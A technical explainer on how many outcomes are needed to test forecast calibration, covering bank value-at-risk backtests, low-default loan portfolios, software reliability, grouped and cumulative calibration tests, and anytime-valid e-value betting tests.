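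Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti, in *Testing the test*, call this the most widely used test of such models and warn that its errors can be substantial. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, points out that the formula requires the logarithm of zero when a year has no exceptions. Under the usual convention that 0⁰ = 1, the statistic for such a year is 5.03, and the test rejects the bank's model for overstating risk. But an accurate bank has an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions, so the test's total false-positive rate is about 9.5%.

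The test also misses many bad models. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that the test has a 65% chance of catching a bank whose true exception rate is 3% with one year of data, and about a 90% chance with two. (Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight exceptions, but the binomial formula gives 65% for a cut-off of seven and only about 50% for eight.) If profits and losses follow a normal curve, a bank that reports the loss it exceeds on 3% of days as the loss it exceeds on 1% of days holds about 20% too little capital. The shortfall is bigger if large losses are more common than a normal curve implies.

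Regulators use a simpler rule, the Basel Committee's three zones. Under this rule, a model with a true rate of 2% still falls in the green zone about 44% of the time. The table gives the chance of each zone over 250 days for a range of true rates, again assuming independent days.

| True exception rate, when the bank says 1% | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
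| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank in the amber zone should expect a higher capital requirement unless it can show that its model is sound. The increase grows with each exception, and in the red zone the capital multiplier is a third higher than in the green zone. This seems a sensible way to use a weak test, because a small penalty based on weak evidence does less harm than a wrong verdict on the model.

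Individual trading desks face a looser limit. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bars a desk from using its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at a stated rate of 1%. If days are independent, a desk with a true rate of 5% has a 52% chance of staying within that limit, although it must also meet a second limit at a stated rate of 2.5%.

Exceptions are not always independent. The 1996 framework notes that one market upheaval can cause many exceptions for the same reason, and it allows supervisors, in extraordinary cases, to treat them more leniently than ten separate failures. Counting exceptions can also fail to detect a model that is right on average but wrong at any given time. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250-day records for a portfolio whose volatility changed from day to day. At the 5% level, Kupiec's whole-record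 test rejected a model that assumed the correct average volatility every day in only 21% of simulations, and one whose constant volatility was too low in 52%.

The Basel zones never penalise overstated risk, and some banks have overstated it a great deal. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, collected 7,354 daily forecasts from Canada's six largest commercial banks. At the stated 1% risk, they expected 74 exceptions, but they found two. The tendency of bad days to coincide across banks can't explain the gap. Even if the six records were identical, leaving about 1,200 separate days, accurate forecasts would have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing two or fewer exceptions. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how far losses in one business offset gains in another.

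### Loans that almost never default

A bank's trading desk gets a new outcome every day, but its safest borrowers may go years without a default. Their observed default rate is then zero, and a prudent bank would not use zero as its forecast.

In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) propose using the upper limit instead. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in its best grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none defaults in a year. For grade C, the 95% limit from 300 independent borrowers is 0.99%. The limit for grade A alone would be about 3%, absurdly higher than C's, just because A has fewer borrowers.

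To avoid this, Pluto and Tasche assume only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly. If A is no riskier than B or C, its default probability is highest when all three grades have the same one. All 800 borrowers then count as evidence about A, and its limit falls to 0.37%. B's limit is 0.43%, based on the 700 borrowers in B and C. The method also works with a few defaults. If two borrowers in B and one in C default, A's limit rises to 0.97%, although nobody in A has defaulted.

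These limits can be much higher when defaults are correlated, because a good year for the economy keeps many borrowers out of trouble at once. When Pluto and Tasche allow for a 12% correlation between the values of borrowers' assets, C's limit after one year without defaults rises from 0.99% to 2.78%. With the same correlation, five years without defaults lower the limit to 0.37%, because the record then covers economic conditions in several years.

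The choice of 95% is also debatable. With the same record of no defaults, A's limit would be 0.09% at a 50% level and 0.86% at a 99.9% level. Pluto and Tasche think levels below 95% are more suitable for this purpose. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, suggests avoiding the choice by starting with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible default probabilities, and updating it on the record. If every probability from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, the updated average after *n* independent borrowers and no defaults is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.12% for 800 borrowers. This gives the bank a single figure, but the bank has to choose a prior instead of a confidence level.

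### Software that must almost never fail

Some systems need failure rates far below anything a bank deals with. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years, assuming the copies fail independently and nobody changes the software in the meantime.

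In 1993 the software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argued that testing alone therefore can't establish such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that after any period without a failure, a Bayesian who started with no useful information should give only even odds that the system will run equally long again without one.

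Combining less reliable parts could reach the target if the parts failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that independence is as hard to test as the target itself. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the system fails only when all three fail in the same hour, the system would fail once in a billion hours if the failures were independent. Checking each program's rate would take only about 3,000 failure-free hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and even rare shared failures would invalidate the calculation.

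A better reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers may also have mathematical proofs about the design, or years of safe operation of similar systems. It is hard to turn this evidence into a prior without claiming to know more than they do. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which assessors give only a limited statement of belief, and the analysis then uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

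For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure before any trials that the probability of failure is at most 0.1%, and has no further opinion. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.999^n}{0.9 \times 0.999^n + 0.1 \times 0.99^n}$$

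This reaches 95% after 83 trials, compared with the 299 that the test without a prior needs to reject 1%.

The saving is much less useful for aircraft software. Suppose the assessor starts 90% sure that the system fails at most once in ten billion hours, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in a billion hours. The same method requires about 95,000 years of operation without a failure. A century without a failure would raise the guaranteed confidence only from 90% to 90.007%, so nearly all of it would still come from the assessor's initial judgement.

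## Records of mixed probabilities: whole-record and bootstrap tests in simulation

Most forecasters use many different probabilities, so even a long record may contain only a few outcomes for each one. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013) describes three heart specialists who stated nearly 1,000 probabilities about congenital heart disease. The data for checking them came from only 200 babies.

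Testing each stated probability separately also leads to calibrated forecasters being judged miscalibrated. In 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a calibrated forecaster can fail at least one 64% of the time. Whole-record tests avoid this by reducing all the forecasts and outcomes to one number.

The simplest such number is the count of events that happened. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should be close to the sum of the stated probabilities, and for independent outcomes its variance is the sum of the *p*(1 − *p*) terms. This test works well on a forecaster who is always too high or always too low. It fails when errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do for an overconfident forecaster whose 10% and 90% events both happen closer to 50% of the time.

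### Spiegelhalter's test

Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, introduced a test that catches overconfidence by asking whether the Brier score is worse than the forecaster's own probabilities imply. Write *y* for the outcome, 1 or 0. For a calibrated forecast of *p*, the squared gap $(y-p)^2$ averages *p*(1 − *p*). The excess over that average simplifies to

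$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p).$$

The test adds up this excess over the whole record and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if the forecaster were calibrated:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If the forecaster is calibrated and there are enough independent outcomes, *Z* roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration when *Z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A large positive value usually means that the forecasts were too extreme, and a large negative value usually means that they were not extreme enough.

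The factor 1 − 2*p* is zero at 50%, so forecasts of 50% don't affect the test. The squared gap for such a forecast is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster said 50% for 1,000 events and all of them happened, *Z* would be undefined, because its numerator and denominator would both be zero. Forecasts near 50% get little weight, since the factor is 0.1 at 45%, compared with 0.8 at 10%.

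The factor also changes sign at 50%. If events happen more often than forecast, forecasts below 50% raise *Z* and forecasts above 50% lower it. A forecaster whose probabilities are all too low can therefore have a *Z* near zero.

### An overconfident forecaster

Suppose a forecaster spreads forecasts equally over five probabilities, and the events happen at these frequencies:

| Stated | True frequency | Average excess per forecast |
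|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.08 |

The average excess over all five is 0.04. Its variance per outcome is 0.0365 if the forecaster is calibrated and 0.0555 at the true frequencies. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power and independent outcomes, the number needed is

$$n = \left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.0365} + 0.84\sqrt{0.0555}}{0.04}\right]^2 \approx 205.$$

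With 38 outcomes, the same calculation gives about 30% power, so the test would miss this forecaster about seven times in ten.

The same test is easier to check as a points system. A surprise is an event that happens after a forecast below 50%, or doesn't happen after a forecast above 50%. A surprise at 10% or 90% scores two points, and one at 30% or 70% scores one. Over 205 outcomes, 41 at each probability, a calibrated forecaster averages 41 points and the overconfident one averages 61.5. A forecaster fails the test with 55 points or more, which the overconfident one reaches about 80% of the time.

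The normal approximation is rough for short records. With 40 outcomes, eight at each probability, the ±1.96 rule flags a forecaster as miscalibrated at 14 points or more, or at two or fewer. Exact binomial calculations give this rule 33% power and a false-positive rate of 6.3%, above the intended 5%. Raising the upper threshold to 15 points lowers the false-positive rate to 4.3% and the power to 25%.

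### Cox's intercept and slope

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a test that also estimates how the forecasts should change. It works with log-odds, where the log-odds of *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The tester fits a straight line that predicts the true log-odds from the stated ones:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{event})}{1-P(\text{event})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means the forecasts are too low. The test is whether the best-fitting pair is further from (0, 1) than chance would explain.

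For the overconfident forecaster above, the slope approaches about 0.65 as the record grows. A slope of 0.65 turns a stated 10% into 19%, close to the true 20%. Under the same assumptions, a joint test of intercept and slope needs about 230 outcomes, compared with 205 for Spiegelhalter's test. The joint test needs the extra 25 because it can also detect a forecaster whose probabilities are too high or too low throughout.

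The test is poor at detecting errors that a straight line can't describe. If a forecaster's probabilities are too high at 20% and 60% but too low at 40% and 80%, the best-fitting line may be very close to the line for perfect calibration.

### Grouping the forecasts

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which dates from 1980, makes no assumption about the shape of the error. The tester sorts the forecasts into groups, usually ten of equal size, and compares the number of events in each group with the number expected. If group *g* has $n_g$ forecasts averaging $\bar p_g$ and $O_g$ events, the statistic is

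$$X^2 = \sum_g \frac{(O_g - n_g\bar p_g)^2}{n_g\,\bar p_g(1-\bar p_g)}.$$

Each term is the square of the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. If the outcomes are independent and the forecasts were made without seeing them, the sum roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group.

The result depends on where the groups begin and end. Suppose events forecast at 25% happen 35% of the time, events forecast at 35% happen 25% of the time, and there are equally many of each. A group running from 20% to 40% has an average forecast of 30% and an observed frequency of 30%, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. Splitting the group at 30% reveals an error of ten percentage points in each half. But narrower groups contain fewer outcomes, so their observed frequencies are noisier.

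Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, repeat the standard criticisms that the test's number of groups is arbitrary and that its statistic doesn't show the direction of the forecasts' errors. A tester who tries several groupings and reports the worst result will also judge too many calibrated forecasters to be miscalibrated.

Machine-learning evaluations often use a related measure, the binned calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency across the groups, usually weighted by group size. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a positive error, because each group's observed frequency differs a little from the true probability by chance, and absolute gaps can't cancel out.

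The effect is large in short records. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at each of the five probabilities in the example, the expected binned error is 7.0 percentage points. The overconfident forecaster's true average error is only 6 points, though their measured error would average about 10. With 2,000 outcomes instead of 100, the perfect forecaster's expected binned error falls to about 1.6 points.

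More outcomes do not help if the tester uses them all to make narrower groups. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* proves that the expected binned error then stays above a fixed positive number, even for a perfect forecaster. In the paper's tests of an image classifier, the binned error changed greatly with the number of groups for each of five classes of about 1,300 images. It was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 groups when all 1.28 million images were analyzed together.

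### Consistency resampling and the ordinary bootstrap

A tester can find out how large any of these statistics would be by chance, without relying on a normal or chi-squared curve. The method, consistency resampling, simulates a forecaster who made the same forecasts and was calibrated:

1. Calculate the chosen statistic from the real record.
2. Keep every forecast as it is, and discard the real outcomes.
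3. Draw a new outcome for each forecast, so that an event forecast at 10% happens with probability 10%.
4. Calculate the same statistic, with the same rule for groups, from the simulated record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 10,000.
6. Add one to the number of simulated statistics at least as bad as the real one, and divide by the number of simulations plus one. The result is the p-value.

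For the record of 100 outcomes with 20 at each probability, this puts the 5% threshold for the binned error at about 11 points. The overconfident forecaster's binned error averages about 10 points, so the test would usually miss the miscalibration. Treating a binned error of 10 points as proof of miscalibration would also misclassify a fair number of calibrated forecasters.

Some versions also redraw the forecasts by sampling from the record with replacement before drawing the outcomes. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) credits the name to Bröcker and Smith, who used the method in 2007 to draw error bars on reliability diagrams. Step 3 draws the outcomes independently, so the simulated records will vary too little if the real questions shared causes. The p-value also assumes that the tester looks at the record once, at a point chosen beforehand.

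The ordinary bootstrap also simulates records, but it does not assume that the forecaster is calibrated. It draws pairs of forecast and outcome from the real record, with replacement, until it has a new record of the same length. Repeating this shows how much a statistic would vary if the forecaster kept performing as in the real record, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval.

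Bootstrap and consistency resampling give different results for a record of ten forecasts at 10% where no event happened. Every bootstrap record also has no events, so the interval for the true frequency runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten outcomes can't prove the event impossible. Consistency resampling draws new outcomes with a 10% chance of an event each time, so only about 35% of its records have no events.

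A bootstrap interval is still useful for a quantity that can fall above or below its ideal value. An interval of 0.5 to 0.8 for Cox's slope, for example, shows that the forecaster is overconfident and roughly by how much. But an interval for the binned calibration error is misleading, because it will usually lie above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resampling makes this worse by adding random variation to the gaps between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, which already contain some.

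### Tests that need no groups

Cumulative tests avoid grouping the forecasts. The tester sorts them from lowest to highest and keeps a running total of *y* − *p*. If the forecaster is calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If events in some range happen more often than forecast, the total rises steadily through that range. The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by the square root of the sum of the *p*(1 − *p*) terms. In long records, a calibrated forecaster's statistic averages 1.25, according to *Metrics of calibration*, and exceeds about 2.24 only 5% of the time.

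Sadatsafavi and Petkau add a second check, which they call the bridge test. It combines two measures. The first is the final value of the running total, which compares the total number of events with the number forecast. The second is how far the path strays from a straight line between its start and end. In large samples, these measures are independent if the forecaster is calibrated, so their p-values combine easily into one.

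They compared it with three others on 100, 250 and 1,000 independent outcomes, using 2,500 simulated records for each case and a 5% false-conviction rate. When the errors followed a straight line in log-odds, Cox's test had the most power, as expected from theory, and the bridge test usually came second, ahead of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and the plain cumulative test. When the errors were curved, Cox's test sometimes had little power. The plain cumulative test did better than the bridge test mainly when the forecasts had the right shape but were too high or too low.

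Sadatsafavi and Petkau also checked how often the two cumulative tests wrongly labeled a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated, using 10,000 simulated records per case. With 50 or 100 outcomes, both tests did so less than 5% of the time, which also reduces their power to detect real miscalibration. From 250 outcomes, the rate was close to 5%. For shorter records, Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest simulating outcomes from the forecasts, as in consistency resampling.

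Their example with real patients shows that a test on the total count can miss miscalibration. They fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to only 500 patients, then tested it on 23,034 others, of whom 6.8% died. The average forecast was within about 0.1 percentage points of the death rate, and the test on the total gave a p-value of 0.49, but the bridge test gave a p-value below 0.001. The model overstated the risk by 8.6 percentage points on average among patients with a stated risk above about 23%, and understated it by 0.4 points among the rest. The same kind of model fitted to 17,796 patients passed, with a p-value of 0.27.

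Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, studied the cumulative test on simulated daily forecasts, with records of 91 to 728 days. Each day's state in the simulated weather-like process depended on the day before, so the outcomes were not independent. The test allows for this as long as each outcome is known before the next forecast. Across 5,000 simulated records per case, it wrongly found calibrated forecasters of yes-or-no events to be miscalibrated between 3.6% and 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

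The cumulative test's power depended on the kind of error. When Bröcker distorted the probabilities with a single smooth wave, a regression test similar to Cox's had more power, especially for short records and small distortions. Bröcker then distorted forecasts of an average and adjusted them so that no straight-line correction could improve them. The regression test had almost no power against these forecasts, while the cumulative test gained power as the records grew.

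Another way to avoid choosing groups by hand is to derive them from the data. Gneiting and Resin sort the forecasts and merge neighbours whenever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. This assumes that the forecaster ranked the events correctly on average. A tester can then measure how much better the merged frequencies fit the outcomes than the original forecasts do.

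Frequencies estimated from the record always fit it at least as well as the forecasts do, because they come from the same outcomes, so the tester has to work out how much improvement to expect by chance. Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration of Mean Estimates*, note that this usually takes simulation. Their alternative splits the record, estimates the true frequencies on one part and compares them with the forecasts on the other. It keeps the rate of wrongly rejecting calibrated forecasters below its limit at any sample size, but it is conservative and has less power than the classical test.

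### When the error could have any shape

Lee and colleagues asked how small an error any test could reliably detect if the tester knew almost nothing about the error's shape. They proved that the tester must assume more than continuity, because a continuous gap between the true frequency and the forecast can swing up and down so quickly that no test can detect it from a finite record.

They therefore assume that the gap is smooth, to a degree *s*. At *s* = 1, for example, it can't change faster than some fixed rate as the forecast changes. For yes-or-no events, the smallest detectable error then shrinks with the number of outcomes as

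$$\varepsilon \propto n^{-2s/(4s+1)}.$$

This is the minimax rate, so no test can improve on it in the worst case. At *s* = 1 it is $n^{-2/5}$, so halving the error to be detected takes about 5.7 times as many outcomes, compared with four times as many for a single repeated probability. The formula leaves out a constant, so it shows how the number of outcomes needed grows as the error shrinks, but not how many are needed to test a particular forecaster.

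T-Cal, the test Lee and colleagues propose, achieves this rate. Like the binned calibration error, it groups the forecasts and squares the average gap in each group, but it subtracts the part that chance alone would contribute. Squaring the average gap multiplies each outcome's error by itself and by the other errors in the group. T-Cal removes the squared errors, which can't be negative. The remaining products average zero for a calibrated forecaster, so the statistic does too.

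The best number of groups grows with the number of outcomes. At *s* = 1 it is roughly $n^{2/5}$, or about 16 for 1,000 outcomes and 40 for 10,000. Since nobody knows *s* in practice, another version of T-Cal runs a separate test with 2, 4, 8 and more groups, and divides the false-conviction rate among these tests. This lowers its sensitivity only slightly in large samples.

Lee and colleagues simulated forecasters whose true frequencies swung repeatedly above and below their forecasts, using records of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 independent outcomes and a 5% false-conviction rate. T-Cal missed fewer of these forecasters than the other tests did. Cox's test and a test with a fixed number of groups failed to detect narrow swings, and longer records did not help. These results matter for image classifiers, which can produce thousands of outcomes in minutes. A person with 200 resolved forecasts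 is more likely to be generally overconfident than to be too high at 31% and too low at 34%, and a test designed for such swings would waste most of the record.

### Testing one forecaster against another

A forecaster can be calibrated and still ignore information that somebody else has. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, test for this. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if the stated probabilities are still right after we account for what the other forecasters said. For example, suppose Anna gives a set of events a 30% chance each. If they happen 50% of the time when Ben says 60%, and 10% of the time when Ben says 10%, Anna may be calibrated but isn't cross-calibrated with Ben.

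Grouping requires very many outcomes here. Two forecasters with five groups each produce 25 combinations, some of them rare. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an earlier test, which a forecaster passes only if the observed frequency falls in the stated interval for every combination that occurs. A cross-calibrated forecaster passed 11% of the time with 10,000 outcomes, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million.

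Their own tests are for forecasts that assign probabilities to the possible values of a number, such as next year's inflation. In one simulation with independent outcomes, the first forecaster knew how variable the outcome would be each time, and the second had only a general idea. Each was calibrated when judged alone. At a 5% false-conviction rate, a test of the second forecaster against the first had 15.6% power with 50 forecasts and 53.3% with 200. Also conditioning on the second forecaster's own forecasts, which added nothing useful, reduced the power to 13.9% and 46.4%.

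A different test, which looks for errors in the average, had 12.2% power in the same case with 200 forecasts and 13.5% with 5,000. More data barely helped because the second forecaster's averages were right. The ranking of the two approaches reversed in another example with 50 forecasts, where the first test had 16.8% power against one faulty forecaster and the regression approach, which also checks the shape of the errors, had 73.4%. For larger faults, power was above 97% at 50 forecasts.

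### The medical rule of 100 to 200 events

Researchers who check medical risk models on new patients often follow a rule of thumb that calls for at least 100 patients who had the event, and preferably 200. The rule is based on events because the variance of the total number of events is the sum of the *p*(1 − *p*) terms, which for rare events is close to the number expected. Adding thousands of patients with almost no risk barely improves the test. When more than half of the patients are expected to have the event, those without it are the smaller group.

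The figure of 100 comes from simulations by Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues in 2005, using a model for patients treated for testicular cancer. They looked for the sample size needed to detect several faults with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting that the stated odds were 1.5 times too high took 111 events, and detecting a substantial loss of discrimination took 81 to 106. They suggested at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. In 2016 Gary Collins and colleagues drew many smaller samples from a large set of patient records and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more.

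So the rule depends on particular models and on the errors those researchers considered worth detecting. Suppose every patient has a stated risk of 10%, so that 1,000 patients give 100 expected events. If outcomes are independent, a two-sided test at the 5% level then has 80% power when the true risk is about 12.7%. With 2,000 patients and 200 expected events, it has the same power when the true risk is about 11.9%.

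When events happen about half the time, it takes about 200 outcomes to collect 100 events and 100 non-events. That is close to the 205 that Spiegelhalter's test needs to detect the overconfident forecaster, but far fewer than it takes to detect a smaller or less regular error.

### Choosing a test

The table compares four tests on two forecasters who spread their forecasts equally over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first is the overconfident forecaster from the example. The second is five percentage points too high at every level, so events given 90% happen 85% of the time. Each figure is the approximate number of independent outcomes needed for 80% power at a 5% false-conviction rate. Tests that have a direction are two-sided.

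| Test | Overconfident | Five points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of events | no number is enough | 530 |
| Spiegelhalter's test | 205 | no number is enough |
| Cox's intercept and slope together | 230 | 650 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow with five groups | 270 | 720 |

For each forecaster, the five-group test needs about a third more outcomes than the best specialised test. This is a small disadvantage compared with choosing the wrong specialised test. The total-count test flags the overconfident forecaster as miscalibrated only about 7% of the time, however long the record is. Spiegelhalter's test flags the second forecaster about 5% of the time, no more often than it flags a calibrated one.

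A tester who suspects that a forecaster's probabilities are generally too high or too low should therefore use the total count. Spiegelhalter's test is a good choice for forecasts that seem too extreme or too timid, unless many of them are near 50%. Cox's test suits a tester who suspects either fault, or who wants to correct the forecasts afterwards. If the tester suspects only one probability, such as the forecaster's 5% risks, a binomial test on those forecasts alone is better than any of the four tests.

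The bridge test is a sensible default when there are a few hundred outcomes and the shape of the error is unknown. T-Cal is worth using when there are thousands of outcomes and the error may change direction many times across the probability scale. With fewer than about 250 outcomes, the threshold for any whole-record test should come from consistency resampling.

The tester has to make this choice before seeing the outcomes, because running every test and reporting the worst result raises the false-conviction rate. The tester can plan two tests in advance if they split the 5% false-conviction rate between them. With the total count and Spiegelhalter's test at 2.5% each, the tester would need about 245 outcomes to detect the overconfident forecaster with 80% power, and about 640 to detect the one who is five points too high.

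## Testing as outcomes arrive: e-values and anytime-valid tests

The tests described so far assume that the tester fixes the number of outcomes in advance and looks at the record once. In practice, questions resolve one at a time, people watch the running score, and critics tend to speak up when the score looks bad.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives every event a 10% chance, and outcomes are independent. After each outcome, a tester runs a one-sided binomial test and declares the forecaster miscalibrated as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. This happens if at least two of the first three events occur, three of the first eight, four of the first 14 or five of the first 20. A single test at outcome 20 would wrongly reject the forecaster 4.3% of the time, but the chance of failing at least one of the first 20 tests is 9.1%.

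The risk of wrongly finding a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated grows with the number of checks. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated this risk for a two-sided 5% test repeated at equal intervals on a long record of independent results. It is 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that someone who checks a model's calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. That is right if each day's test uses fresh data. If the tester instead re-tests one growing record, successive tests share most of their data, and the chance of a false alarm within a year is a little under half. Tests that compare forecasters have the same weakness. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*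 (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) reports simulations in which common 5% tests of whether one forecaster beats another gave false rejections up to 15% of the time when the tester could choose when to stop.

### A bet against the forecaster

An anytime-valid test remains valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. The simplest way to build one is to let the tester bet against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds.

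If a forecaster says 10%, a contract that pays $1 when the event happens should cost 10 cents. The tester starts with $1 and buys λ contracts for every dollar currently held. A negative λ means selling contracts, which is a bet that the event won't happen. Let *p* be the forecast and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Each outcome then changes the tester's wealth *W* as follows:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,[1+\lambda_t(y_t-p_t)]$$

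The tester can choose a new stake λ each time, using everything known so far, but must choose it before the outcome is known. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − *p*) and 1/*p* so that wealth never falls below zero.

If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens with probability *p*, and the expected value of the multiplier is

$$p\,[1+\lambda(1-p)] + (1-p)\,[1-\lambda p] = 1 + \lambda p(1-p) - \lambda p(1-p) = 1.$$

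So the tester's expected wealth after the next outcome equals their current wealth. Applying this to each outcome in turn shows that expected wealth is 1 at every point in the record, whatever betting strategy the tester uses. Wealth is therefore an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. Statisticians call the sequence of wealth values a test martingale.

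In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often such a sequence gets large:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

If the tester stops betting once wealth reaches $20, expected wealth against a calibrated forecaster is still $1, because stopping is the same as staking zero from then on. The tester can therefore reach $20 at most 5% of the time, since reaching it more often would raise expected wealth above $1. Convicting when wealth reaches $20 keeps the false-conviction rate to at most 5%. The tester can check after every outcome, stop at any time, or resume a year later. One divided by the highest wealth so far is also a p-value that stays valid however often the tester checks.

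The proof works even if outcomes aren't independent, but it requires each forecast to be right given the earlier forecasts and outcomes. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. If events alternate between happening and not happening, a forecaster who always says 50% is right about the overall frequency, but a tester who spots the pattern can double their money on every bet.

For a tester who thinks the true frequency is *q*, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is λ = (*q* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. An event then multiplies wealth by *q*/*p*, and a non-event multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). With *q* fixed, wealth is the Bayes factor for *q* against *p*. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) notes that practically every e-value for a single yes-or-no forecast can be written as a bet of this form.

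Suppose the tester bets on a true frequency of 30% against the forecaster who gave ten events a 10% chance and saw three happen. Each event triples the tester's wealth and each non-event cuts it by two-ninths, so the tester ends with 27 × (7/9)⁷, or $4.65, far too little to conclude that the forecaster is miscalibrated. If all three events had come within the first four outcomes, the tester's wealth would have reached at least $21, enough to stop and draw that conclusion then.

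### How long a conviction takes

Wealth multiplies, so its logarithm adds up. If the true frequency is *q* and the tester bets on *q*, the logarithm of wealth rises by an average amount per outcome called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The tester convicts when the logarithm of wealth reaches ln(1/α), so the expected wait is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

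If the stated probability is 10% and the true probability is 20%, *D* is 0.0444. With α = 5%, the numerator is 3.00, so the test needs about 67 outcomes. It needs about 149 if the stated probability is 50% and the true probability is 60%.

The actual averages are slightly higher, because the last event usually carries wealth past 20, but they can't exceed 83 and 158. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that the formula is also a lower limit on the average wait for any test on independent outcomes that keeps the false-conviction rate at α and is certain to convict a miscalibrated forecaster eventually.

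The bet is one-sided, so these numbers should be compared with an exact one-sided test, which at the 5% level needs 78 outcomes for 80% power to tell 10% from 20%. The exact two-sided test needs 94. To test in both directions, a bettor can put half the money on each, which raises the wait given by the formula from 67 to 83 outcomes.

The average wait also differs from the sample size that gives 80% power. Waits vary widely between records, and a few very long ones pull up the average. In the 10% against 20% case, about half of the detections come within 55 outcomes, but detecting 80% of such forecasters takes about 105.

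The tester in this example also knew the true frequency, which testers usually don't. A tester who bets on 20% when the truth is 14% loses money in the long run, even though the forecaster is miscalibrated, because that bet grows only if the true frequency is above 14.5%. To avoid relying on one guess, the tester can divide the dollar evenly among many bettors, each with a different guess at *q*. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that an average of e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. Bettors who guessed badly lose nearly all their money, so most of the total ends up with those who guessed well.

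The table compares the options using one-sided tests, assuming independent outcomes and a 5% false-conviction rate. The last column is for a tester who knows only that the true frequency is higher than the stated one and spreads the money evenly over all higher frequencies. The figures in the last two columns are approximations.

| Stated | True | One test at a fixed number, 80% power | Bet on the true frequency: shortest average wait | Same bet: 80% convicted by | Spread bet: average wait |
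|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 78 | 67 | 105 | 110 |
| 50% | 60% | 158 | 149 | 220 | 215 |

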